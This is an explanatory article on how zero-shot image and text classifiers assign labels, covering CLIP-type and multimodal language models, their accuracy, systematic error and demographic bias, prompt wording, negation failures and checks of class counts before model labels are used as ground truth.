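# Errors and Bias in Zero-Shot Classification, and How to Check Model Labels Before Using Them as Ground Truth

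## How a zero-shot classifier assigns labels, and what can be wrong with them

Zero-shot classification means sorting images or texts into classes that the user names when they run the model, without first training it on labelled examples of the task. For example, a biologist can type "fox", "dog" and "badger" and have a program sort a million photographs from wildlife cameras overnight. The programs that can do this are foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and people use for many different tasks. The class list is the set of possible answers, the prompt is the wording in which the user gives the model a class or a question, and the model label is the class that the model returns for an item.

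Model labels are cheap, but reference labels, which come from trained people or medical tests, usually are not, so researchers and companies increasingly use model labels as if they were reference labels. This can work well even when a fair number of the labels are wrong, but it can fail with only a few errors if they are concentrated in one class, one kind of setting or one group of people. Errors become concentrated partly because of how the models learn.

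### Matching pictures to captions

The best-known zero-shot image classifier is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Models with this design are called CLIP-type models.

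Training runs on batches of N image-text pairs. Comparing every image in the batch with every text gives N × N cosine similarities (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles). N of these belong to true pairs and the remaining N² − N to mismatches, and training pushes the first up and the second down. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step involved more than a billion mismatches. With $v_i$ for the vector of image i, $t_i$ for the vector of its text (both scaled to length 1) and $s$ for a scale that the model learns along the way, training minimises

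$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,v_i\cdot t_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,v_j\cdot t_i}}\right]$$

The first fraction is large when image i fits its own text better than it fits any other text in the batch, and the second is large when text i fits its own image better than it fits any other image.

This formula rewards high similarity between a picture and the text people wrote next to it, and does not measure whether an object is present. If most photographs captioned "fishing boat" show open water, then open water will raise the similarity to "fishing boat" even in a picture with no boat. A feature like this, which often accompanies a class but does not define it, is called a shortcut. Ordinary classifiers also learn shortcuts, but Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) point out in *Scaling Vision-Language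 Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* that zero-shot use skips the task-specific training during which a developer might have corrected them.

To classify an image, the user writes one text per class, typically "a photo of a {class}" with the class name filled in. The text encoder turns each text into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the image, and the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity to the image wins. That is the whole rule. Many programs also report a probability for each class, using a formula called softmax, which *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives in the form

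$$p_c = \frac{e^{s\,v\cdot t_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,v\cdot t_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the class list (the paper divides by a temperature, which is the same as multiplying by $s$).

Suppose the biologist's photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a fox", 0.25 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.20 to "a photo of a badger". With $s$ = 100, the cap Radford and colleagues put on CLIP's scale to keep training stable, the similarities become 27, 25 and 20. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between these numbers, so the three exponentials can be written relative to the fox's as 1, e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and e⁻⁷ ≈ 0.001. Dividing each by their sum gives 88% for fox, 12% for dog and 0.1% for badger.

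So a difference of 0.02 in cosine similarity becomes odds of more than seven to one. Much of that confidence comes from the scale. At about 14, the scale at which CLIP's training began, the same three similarities would give 47%, 35% and 17%. The percentages also depend on the other labels on the list. If "fox" is removed, the same photograph is labeled a dog with 99% confidence, although its similarity to "dog" hasn't changed. The probabilities always add up to 100%, even for a photograph of an empty field. Only a test can show whether answers given with 88% confidence are right 88% of the time, a property called calibration.

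Some CLIP-type models are trained with a different loss. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Google models trained to predict, separately for each image-text combination, whether the two belong together. These models still assign the class with the highest score.

### Models that write their answer

A multimodal language model accepts images and text and answers in text. To classify an image, the user supplies it with a prompt that lists the classes and asks for one of them. The model's reply is not limited to a fixed set of outputs, so separate software has to match it to a class. A text-only language model classifies a news article or a court ruling in the same way, with the document pasted into the prompt.

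Matching a model's answer to a label can be difficult. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models on images from ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object and animal classes. It used three set-ups: a free description that software then maps to the nearest class name, a multiple-choice question with four options, and a prompt containing all 1,000 names. When given all 1,000 names, the models sometimes wrote something that was not on the list, despite clear instructions. InternVL3.5 did so for 0.9% of images, GPT-4o for 5.3%, Qwen3-VL for 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%.

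Earlier evaluations had counted replies outside the list of class names as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead assigned each one to the class name closest in meaning, which raised accuracy on the original ImageNet labels from 43.4% to 52.7% for LLaVA-OneVision and by one point for GPT-4o. LLaVA-OneVision's gain of about nine points came from a processing step outside the model. Replies outside the list may also be worth keeping as a hint that the list does not fit the image. GPT-4o gave them for 16.4% of images that contained none of the 1,000 classes, three times its usual rate. A CLIP-type model can only choose from the list, so it gives no such hint.

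Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the outputs of commercial models are not repeatable and that a given version may become unavailable. Anyone who plans to publish results based on such labels should store the labels with the model version and the full prompt.

### How accurate the current models are

In 2021 CLIP labelled 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly. This matched ResNet-50, a well-known classifier that had trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled examples, of which CLIP used none. The figure is now history. Tschannen and colleagues reported 85.0% for the largest SigLIP 2 model in February 2025, and *Perception Encoder* (2025) gave 85.4% for the largest of a family from Meta two months later. In November 2026 *Clipstral* (2026), which introduces a model from the French company Mistral, compared the main families with downloadable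 weights under one protocol. Four of them, with their zero-shot accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Developer | ImageNet | Car models | Aircraft models | Satellite scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-G (Perception Encoder) | Meta | 85.2 | 94.6 | 77.7 | 76.9 |
| SigLIP2-g | Google | 84.0 | 95.8 | 54.5 | 76.7 |
| MetaCLIP 2-bigG | Meta | 83.1 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 75.0 |
| Clipstral | Mistral | 82.3 | 95.2 | 67.8 | 77.6 |

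These scores are slightly optimistic, because each is the best result over four image resolutions and three ways of fitting the picture to the model, and a user without reference labels cannot tell which combination is best. The four models have similar scores on ImageNet, but their aircraft scores span 23 points. SigLIP2-g ranks second on ImageNet and is the best of the four at telling cars apart, but it is the worst by a wide margin at telling aircraft apart, so it would be a mistake to choose it for an aviation archive because of its ImageNet score.

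*Clipstral* also includes a test of 191 large photographs, each with one correct caption and one to three wrong ones that differ only in a small detail of the scene. Human annotators picked the right caption 98.6% of the time, but every model scored within ten points of chance on the full images.

Multimodal language models are less accurate than CLIP-type models on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues measured accuracies of 72.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 71.0% for Qwen3-VL and 69.5% for Google's Gemma 4, against 86.7% for the largest SigLIP 2. (The SigLIP 2 figure is above 85.0% because they left out images that show none of the classes and merged classes that mean the same thing.) Part of the gap comes from errors in ImageNet's own labels, about 12% of which are incorrect. With corrected labels, GPT-5.4 rose to 77.6% and SigLIP 2 to 89.0%.

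### Random and systematic error

An accuracy of 85% leaves open which 15% the model got wrong, and for someone who wants to use the labels this matters more than the figure itself. Take 1,000 street photographs, of which 100 show a bicycle according to the reference labels. A model labels all of them, and the counts go into a confusion matrix, a table that sets reference labels against model labels:

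| | Model: bicycle | Model: no bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: bicycle | 80 | 20 |
| Reference: no bicycle | 36 | 864 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here 944 out of 1,000, or 94.4%. However, a program that answered "no bicycle" every time would reach 90%. Two other measures are less misleading. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rejects, here 864 out of 900, or 96%. With more than two classes, the matrix has more rows and columns, and the large numbers off the diagonal show which class the model mistakes for which.

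Now suppose that half the photographs date from the daytime and half from the night, with 50 bicycles in each half. If the errors are random, meaning equally likely for every kind of photograph, the model finds about 40 bicycles by day and 40 by night. But the same matrix could arise from 48 by day and 32 by night. This is systematic error: error that is more likely for some kinds of item than for others, so that it does not average out. Spread the 36 false alarms evenly, 18 to each half, and the model reports 66 bicycles by day and 50 by night. A researcher would conclude that people cycle less after dark. In truth the numbers are equal, and the night-time count is right only by luck, because 18 missed bicycles happen to cancel 18 false alarms. A million more photographs would make the false finding look more certain. (Random error is not harmless either. It can badly inflate the count of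 a rare class, but if its rates are the same in both halves it will not invent a difference between them.)

Taking a majority vote among models does not help much. Volkov and colleagues note that voting among human annotators reduces random errors but not shared biases, and the same reasoning applies to models. They also chose two models whose errors tend not to coincide, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, and looked at the ImageNet images on which both gave the same label. That label was still wrong for 4.7% of those images.

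Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where the classifier does worst, exposes patterns like the one in the bicycle example. Sarridis and colleagues form the subgroups by combining the class with every feature that might serve as a shortcut. For the street photographs this gives four: bicycle by day (96% correct), bicycle by night (64%), and no bicycle by day or by night (96% each). Worst-group accuracy is therefore 64%, thirty points below the overall accuracy. A real gap can be wider. Sarridis and colleagues tested models on cars pasted into matching and mismatching surroundings. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%.

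The measure depends on which subgroups are listed. A failure in rain will not show up if nobody separated wet days from dry ones. The smallest subgroup also tends to hold few items, so its accuracy estimate is the least certain in the table.

### Two meanings of bias

When the subgroups are groups of people, systematic error is usually called bias. The word covers two problems that need different tests.

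One kind of bias is unequal error rates. A model is biased in this sense if it finds a disease on 90% of the X-rays of men who have it but on 75% of the X-rays of women who have it. Comparing the model's sensitivity for men and women reveals the bias. Because every patient either has the disease or does not, a user with good reference labels can measure this bias and, to some extent, correct for it.

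The other problem arises when the label itself is demeaning or rests on a stereotype. If a CLIP-type model is run on portraits with a class list that includes "criminal", it must assign one of the listed classes to every face. No face has a correct answer, so there are no reference labels from which to calculate sensitivity or accuracy. One can still measure how often the model applies the label to people in each group, but equal rates would not make the label acceptable, because the model would still be calling people criminals. The remedy is generally to remove the class from the list.

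Developers try to reduce both kinds of bias at the source. Tschannen and colleagues, for example, filtered SigLIP 2's training data to reduce the unequal presence of different groups and the association of groups with particular attributes. Such filtering changes what a model learns on average, but it doesn't guarantee unbiased labels for any particular class list.

### Where model labels stand in for ground truth

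The oldest use is annotation. For their corrected version of ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues showed annotators a CLIP-type model's top 20 guesses beside each image, which helped them notice objects they would have missed. Volkov and colleagues concede that the guesses may also have influenced the annotators' choices. Model suggestions can be very good. Kisel and colleagues had annotators review difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new human labels, and the annotators adopted GPT-4o's label, alone or alongside their own, in about half of the cases. Not having its label adopted in the other half is a poor record for an annotator working alone. If a model labels a benchmark that will later test similar models, the benchmark may measure agreement with the labelling model, as Volkov and colleagues point out.

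Researchers also use model labels to measure quantities such as the share of news photographs that show women or the share of posts that contain a threat. They calculate a percentage or run a regression without looking at the individual labels again, so any systematic error in the labels carries over into the result, as with the bicycles.

In the third and least visible use, developers of new models use older ones to select which web images to train on. Sarridis and colleagues describe two versions, DataComp, a family of datasets whose makers kept image-text pairs according to a CLIP model's similarity score, and DFN, which relies on a network trained specifically as a filter. The output is a score, but a cut-off turns it into a label, "keep" or "discard". Filtering improved results on the test with the pasted cars, where models trained on a filtered set of about two billion pairs averaged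 78.7% in the worst group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. But if the filter gives low scores to a certain kind of picture, the next model will be trained on fewer of them, and nobody will be able to find the discarded images by inspecting the filtered dataset.

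## Choosing the classes and their wording

The biologist's photograph had a similarity of 0.27 to "fox", 0.25 to "dog" and 0.20 to "badger", which gave fox a probability of 88%. Suppose she adds "jackal" to the list, and the photograph's similarity to "a photo of a jackal" is 0.28. With the scale still at 100, the exponentials relative to jackal are 1 for jackal, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 for fox, e⁻³ ≈ 0.050 for dog and e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003 for badger. Jackal now has a probability of about 70%, and fox falls from 88% to 26%.

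Only the class list has changed; the photograph and the model are the same. If the animal is a fox, adding the extra class changed a correct label to a wrong one. If it is a jackal, the old list had no correct option, and the program gave a wrong label with 88% confidence. Because labels depend on the class list, a count of foxes means little without the list used to produce it.

Longer lists of classes tend to lower accuracy, because each added class may score above the right one. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger et al., 2021) tested how well the original CLIP could name celebrities in photographs. The model was right 59.2% of the time with 100 names on the list, 43.3% with 1,000 and 42.2% with 2,000.

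### Lists without a right answer

Shortening the list of classes can remove the right one, and the model will still pick from those that remain. Adding a "none of the above" option is meant to prevent this. Multimodal language models can read such an option, but several tests suggest that they rarely choose it.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) removed the correct answer from questions about bird species and dog breeds, leaving three wrong options and "None of the above". When class names were not given, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked "None of the above" for 3.2% of the birds and 3.8% of the dogs, and InternVL2.5-8B picked it for 17.7% and 33.5%. Some models also picked it when the correct answer was listed, so including the option can cause errors on questions a model would otherwise get right.

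A model's confidence may not reveal that the right class is missing from the list. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the right answer from questions about videos, and the six models it tested were about as confident in a wrong option as they had been before. They gave "None of the above" a probability near zero. Moving that option to a different position did not help Qwen3-VL-8B, the only model on which the paper tried it. The models named here are fairly small, and larger ones may do better. Users can test a model by taking a few dozen items with known answers, deleting the right class from each item's list, and counting how often the model chooses "None of the above".

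CLIP-type models treat "none of the above" as just another text to compare with the picture, and few photographs have captions like that. A better approach is to add classes that could take the images that fit none of the original ones. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested such "negative" classes on several models and found that they noticeably reduced how often an image that belonged to none of the original classes was still given one. Random words generally worked best, and for SigLIP and three other models they caused minimal loss of accuracy on images that did belong to an original class. For the wildlife cameras, "an empty field", "a bird" and "a person" would be sensible additions, because those are what the cameras photograph when no fox is around.

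### What happened when researchers added "criminal" to the list

Agarwal and colleagues also tested how the class list affects the way CLIP classifies pictures of people. They gave CLIP (the ViT-L/14 version) 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a dataset balanced by age, gender and race. The list had 21 classes. Fourteen combined one of FairFace's seven race categories with one of its two gender categories. The researchers added three crime-related classes ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

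CLIP put 4.9% of the portraits into a non-human class. The rates by race, in per cent, were very uneven:

| FairFace category | Crime-related classes | Non-human classes |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. Young people had the highest rates of crime-related or non-human labels, at 35.0% for children aged 3 to 9 and 29.5% for those aged 10 to 19.

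The researchers then added one class, "child", and changed nothing else. The rate dropped to 4.3% for ages 3 to 9 and to 14.7% for ages 10 to 19, but barely changed for people in their thirties, from 13.9% to 13.4%. The only ordinary descriptions in the first list were of men and women. None of them fitted a portrait of a four-year-old well, so an offensive class could score highest with a fairly low similarity.

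All seven classes added in this experiment were wrong by design, so every portrait CLIP assigned to one was misclassified. The experiment shows how those errors were distributed across groups. It can't show how often CLIP would call someone a criminal in ordinary use, because CLIP can choose that label only if someone includes "criminal" in the list of classes.

The comparison between races is also harder to interpret than it looks. A portrait ends up under "thief" when its similarity to "thief" beats its similarity to all fourteen demographic classes. This can happen because the first number is high or because the others are low. White portraits had the highest crime-related rate, and one possible reason is that captions seldom mention that a person is white, which would leave the "White" classes with weak similarities. That is a guess. Agarwal and colleagues give only the winning labels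 for this test, and the winners alone cannot separate the two explanations. What the "child" result does establish is that a change to the list can remove most of a disparity without any change to the model. (The figures also belong to one model from 2021; newer models need their own tests on faces.)

### Thresholds are a choice too

Some users want several labels per picture, so they keep every class whose probability exceeds a threshold. Agarwal and colleagues did this with official portraits of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman", which are roughly correct. At 0.5%, the labels also included "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

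If CLIP had spread its probability evenly over 300 occupations, each would have received 0.33%, so a threshold of 0.5% admits labels that score only slightly above that. The researchers found that the lower threshold gave worse labels. But these labels also differed by gender, which random errors would not do. Someone who searches an archive for "housekeeper" at a low threshold would therefore get gender-biased results.

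The second list combined all the labels that the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same portraits. From this list, CLIP attached "brown hair" and "blonde" more often to women and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. It attached only four occupations more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". The measured bias also depended on the threshold. When it was lowered from 4% to 0.5%, the labels distinctive of men included "suit" and "tie" but no longer included "executive", because CLIP now gave that label to women as well.

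### Answer formats for multimodal language models

With a multimodal language model, the user also chooses the answer format. Kisel and colleagues compared the formats on the same ImageNet classes. The table shows percentage accuracy against their corrected labels. Stray replies are answers outside the list. The last column comes from a smaller sample of 625 images, with wrong options chosen to be confusing.

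| Model | Free answer | Full list of 1,000 | Full list, stray replies matched | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.7 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 90.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | 68.2 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 90.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.6 | 52.8 | 62.8 | 90.0 |

The models score within three points of each other when given four options, but almost thirty points apart when given the full list. Someone who picks a model by its multiple-choice score and then gives it a long class list could lose a lot of accuracy without warning. The best format also depends on the model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL did better when they answered freely, while GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 did better when they had the list.

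Multiple-choice scores also depend on the wrong options. When Kisel and colleagues drew these at random, GPT-4o chose the original ImageNet label 99.6% of the time. With similarly named wrong options, this fell to 95.9%. But similar names don't always make a question hard. The nearest names to "lens cap" were "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are easy to tell apart from it in a photograph. The figure fell to 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that another image classifier had confused with the right one. Across their tests, Kisel and colleagues report that harder options lowered accuracy by 10–15%. When GPT-4o had to choose from all 1,000 classes, it scored 74.7% on the same images. So a quoted accuracy of 99% on "image classification" may be due more to easy wrong options than to the model's ability.

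Sending several images in one request saves money but can lower accuracy. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the original labels fell from 42.6% with one image per request to 34.9% with five and 27.2% with ten, while the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL held steady. However, when all ten images in a request came from the same class, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL tended to repeat one label for the whole batch. This inflated GPT-4o's accuracy from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%.

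That gain is an artefact of the sorting, and real archives are often sorted. Wildlife cameras store pictures in sequence, so a model might well label a badger as a fox if its picture follows nine pictures of foxes. Shuffling the images before sending them, or sending them one at a time, avoids the problem.

Asking for a class number instead of a name can lower accuracy. When Kisel and colleagues gave models a numbered class list and had them reply with the number, accuracy on the original labels fell from 74.2% to 70.2% for GPT-4o, from 64.2% to 48.0% for Qwen3-VL, and from 42.6% to 7.7% for LLaVA-OneVision. Numbers are easy to process and rarely fall outside the list, but their format doesn't reveal which ones are wrong.

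### Names that mean more than one thing

In ImageNet, a sorrel is a reddish-brown horse, but most people who write the word on the internet mean a plant. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) tested OpenCLIP, an open re-implementation of CLIP, with ImageNet's original class names and with a revised set from OpenAI. The model recognised 0% of the horses when the class was named "sorrel" and 98% when it was named "common sorrel horse".

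Renaming one class can also change the results for another. When the same researchers replaced OpenAI's class name "coffeemaker" with "coffeepot", accuracy for that class rose from 48% to 84%. Accuracy for "espresso machine", which they had not renamed, rose from 50% to 72%, presumably because the model had been labeling some espresso machine pictures "coffeemaker".

Average accuracy hides most of this. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) found that the largest SigLIP 2 model scored 81.1% on ImageNet with the original class names and 83.5% with OpenAI's. Over 1,000 classes of equal size, that small gap of 2.4 points could come from 24 classes going from completely wrong to completely right, and the average would not show whether the class you want to count is one of them.

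The template around the class name also affects accuracy. In the same tests, accuracy ranged from about 80% with templates such as "a {class} in a video game" to 84.5% with "itap of a {class}" (internet shorthand for "I took a picture"). Averaging the text vectors of seven templates gave 85.0%, more than any single template. Since averaging needs no reference labels and takes almost no extra compute, there is little reason to rely on one template.

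If a benchmark's reference labels are wrong, choosing the wording for each class by its benchmark score makes the model labels reproduce those errors. For "polecat", the best template was "a origami {class}", which scored 84% against 52% for the runner-up, although ImageNet contains no origami polecats. Only 32% of the images in that class have a correct label, so the template's high score probably came from matching mistakes in the reference labels. Similarly, OpenCLIP's accuracy on "canoe" went from 48% to 100% when the class name became "kayak", because every picture in ImageNet's canoe validation set shows a kayak.

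No wording will separate two classes that mean the same thing. ImageNet has one class for laptops and another for notebook computers, and OpenCLIP labelled 36% of the "laptop" images as laptops and 45% as notebooks. *Flaws of ImageNet* identifies 151 classes that overlap with other classes or usually appear in the same pictures as them. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 73.5% on these and 86.6% on the rest. The user can merge such classes, or write a rule that tells them apart and check whether the model follows it.

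Studies differ on how much wording matters. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) changed one part of the prompt at a time and measured the change in similarity. Different templates and synonyms for colours or textures had little effect. Class-name variants, such as a scientific name in place of a common one, had more, but the paper still concludes that small changes of wording are mostly harmless. This is compatible with the large swings above, because a small change in similarity can flip the label when two classes are close. In the fox example, a shift of 0.02 corresponded to odds of seven to one. Fine-grained lists have many close classes. *Constrained Prompt Enhancement for Improving Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested flower species and found that replacing "canterbury bell" with "campanula" or "bellflowers" changed accuracy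 significantly. Using all the synonyms together worked better than using any one of them.

Larger models help with double meanings, but they don't eliminate them. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) broke the image vectors of several CLIP models into components and looked for those that contributed far more than usual to a confident wrong match. They found over 220 failure cases, which involved words with two senses ("crane", the bird or the machine), compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the picture, or shortcuts. Larger models did consistently better. A generic template such as "an image of..." did little for words with two senses, probably because it fits the bird as well as the machine. Context that points to one sense is more promising. A review, *Bridging Lexical Ambiguity and Vision* (2026), gives the example of "a photo of a bat used in sports" versus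 "a bat hanging upside down".

Longer descriptions don't guarantee accurate labels either. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) sorted scanned pages by type with four CLIP models and several sets of class descriptions. Mean accuracy was 35.7%, and neither the model nor the descriptions clearly explained which combinations did well.

Text classification has the same problem. Zhao, Xianlin and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Language Model Bias for Text Classification in True Zero-Shot Learning*, report that accuracy can range from chance to nearly the best known, depending on the prompt template. They attribute this to models' preference for certain label words. A model may favour "good" over "bad" before it has read the review, and the template can strengthen or weaken that preference. Language models in 2026 follow instructions much better than the ones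 in such studies, but replacing the label words with synonyms is still a quick way to check for this preference.

### "No" and "without"

Many practical tasks involve finding images where something is absent. A safety inspector wants to find workers without helmets, and a radiologist wants the X-rays with no sign of pneumonia. CLIP-type models do very poorly with the obvious class list for such a task, such as "a worker with a helmet" and "a worker without a helmet".

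Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* that vision-language models often give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same vector. In one test, the model had to pick the true description of a picture from four options. The original CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true description stated what the picture contained, but only 3% of the time when it stated what the picture did not contain. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Increasing model size from 86 million to 632 million parameters made no difference, and SigLIP was no better than older models.

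Two specialised medical models, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, also lost accuracy when one class negated the other. They first had to choose between two lung findings, and then between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy fell by 15.8 points for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points for CONCH.

The training captions are largely the cause, because people describe what is in a photograph and rarely list what is missing. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that even these captions often do not match the picture. Ignoring the word "no" therefore barely raises a model's training loss.

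Researchers have tried to repair this by training CLIP further on artificial captions with negations, and Alhamoud and colleagues gained 28 points on their multiple-choice questions that way. But *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some models repaired this way collapse and match texts to unrelated images. I would therefore not trust a repaired model without also testing it on classes without negations.

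Object detectors have the same difficulty. When given the prompt "a person without a hat", the detectors tested in *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) marked people in pictures where everybody wore a hat.

Multimodal language models handle negation better, though not reliably. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a "not" and checked whether the answer changed. A model fails if, for example, it still answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. On two sets of questions about images, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its old answer in 39% and 43% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 26% and 31%. The open models in the study repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. These questions are odd, so the failure rate for a plain "Is this worker wearing a helmet?" may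 be much lower. The results are still a good reason to avoid "not" in a prompt when a positive wording exists.

A class defined by the absence of something can usually be worded positively. "A bare-headed worker" can replace "a worker without a helmet", and "an empty street" can replace "a street with no cars". Where no positive wording fits, the user can test only for presence ("a helmet") and treat a low score as absence. The user then has to set the cut-off for "low" from reference labels.

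### Settling on a list

Each class needs a written definition before any model runs, precise enough for two people to label the same twenty items from it and mostly agree. For the biologist, this means deciding whether a fox cub counts as a fox, what to do with a tail at the edge of the frame, and which label a picture with both a fox and a badger gets. If the two people disagree about a case, the model's label for it has no clear meaning. Classes they cannot tell apart should be merged.

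The next step is to provide for items that fit none of the classes. With a CLIP-type model, this means adding classes for other items that are likely to appear. With a multimodal language model, it means adding a "none of these" option and an instruction that explains it. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) distinguishes between telling a model to abstain if it is unsure and telling it to abstain if none of the choices is correct. The second instruction fits here because a model can be confident in a wrong option. The deletion test described earlier will show whether the model follows this instruction.

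The user can then write three or four reasonable versions of the prompt and two versions of the list, run them all on the same sample of perhaps 1,000 items, and count how many labels differ between versions. Suppose two wordings disagree on 80 of 1,000 photographs. If each photograph has only one right label, at least one wording is wrong about each of those 80, so the two runs contain at least 80 errors in total and the worse run has at least 40. This gives a minimum error rate without any reference labels, but not a maximum, because both wordings can make the same mistake.

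It also helps to see which classes the labels flip between. Eighty flips scattered over the whole list are a nuisance, but if 60 of them are between "fox" and "jackal", the fox count depends on the wording and those two definitions need more work. For multimodal language models, a repeat run with the identical prompt shows how many flips happen without a change in wording.

The user should settle the list of classes, their wording, the template, the threshold and the batch size, and write them down, before looking at any result of interest. The choice of prompt can change a study's conclusions, and a researcher who can see which of six prompts gives the expected trend will find it hard to choose fairly. If some reference labels are available, they can help to pick the wording, but the user should then measure accuracy on other items, because the chosen prompt will have done well partly by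 luck on the items used to choose it.

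## Checking class counts before collecting reference labels

Once the biologist has settled the list and the wording, she can run the model over her whole archive and count how many photographs it assigns to each class. These counts require no further labeling, and they can reveal large errors before anyone checks a photograph by hand.

### Overfull and empty classes

ImageNet's training set suits this test because its 1.3 million photographs are spread almost evenly over 1,000 classes, so a perfect classifier would put roughly 1,300 in each. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a small version of the original CLIP put more than 3,500 of these photographs in one class. Only about 1,300 of those labels could be right, so at least 2,200 were wrong, and the precision of that class (the share of its labels that are right) was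 at most 37%.

Many of the most-predicted classes had much lower precision than classes with fewer predictions. When a class has few labels, those labels may well be right, but with 200 labels and 1,300 true members, its sensitivity cannot exceed about 15%. Wang and colleagues found uneven predictions on five other benchmarks, including handwritten digits and satellite images.

Keeping only the confident labels made the imbalance worse in this case. At a confidence threshold of 95%, more than 60 of the 1,000 classes had no labels left. The remaining labels were more precise overall, so a user who checked only precision would have missed the problem.

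Wang and colleagues attribute much of the imbalance to confusion between similar classes. They averaged the image vectors of each class to find its centre and measured how close the nearest other centres were. The ten classes that CLIP predicted least usually had close neighbours. If two classes look nearly alike and one name scores slightly higher on such pictures, CLIP chooses that name almost every time and leaves the other class nearly empty. CLIP also splits the probability between close neighbours, which probably explains why so few of their labels pass a strict threshold.

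This explains the empty classes better than the overfull ones. The ten most-predicted classes tended to differ from the other classes, so their extra pictures did not simply come from one similar class. Their names may fit many kinds of picture moderately well.

### Classes that were rare in training

The second cause is that some things seldom appear in the training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in several training sets. They searched the captions for each concept, ran an image tagger over the pictures, and counted the pairs in which both matched. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

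$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training examples})$$

Going from 100 training examples of a concept to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. This pattern held when the researchers used a training set without the 50 million images most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in models trained only on synthetic images. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data.

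In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a different method to count the captions for each class. They had a language model list synonyms for the class, searched the captions for all of them, and used a second language model to discard captions about something else, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". CLIP's accuracy was below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including night snake. Across nine benchmarks, an OpenCLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs averaged 52.5% on the rarest fifth of classes and 65.7% on the others. With two billion pairs, the averages were 58.4% and 68.6%, so the gap narrowed from 13.2 to 10.2 percentage points.

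Some of these failures come from the choice of class name. "ATM" is ten times as common as "cash machine" in the captions that Parashar and colleagues searched. When they replaced every class name with its most common synonym, the smaller model's accuracy on the rare classes rose from 52.5% to 56.9%. An early test on chest X-rays, *Towards Reliable Zero Shot Classification in Self-Supervised Models with Conformal Prediction* (2022), found that the model did worse on a label the further the label's text vector lay from those of the training captions.

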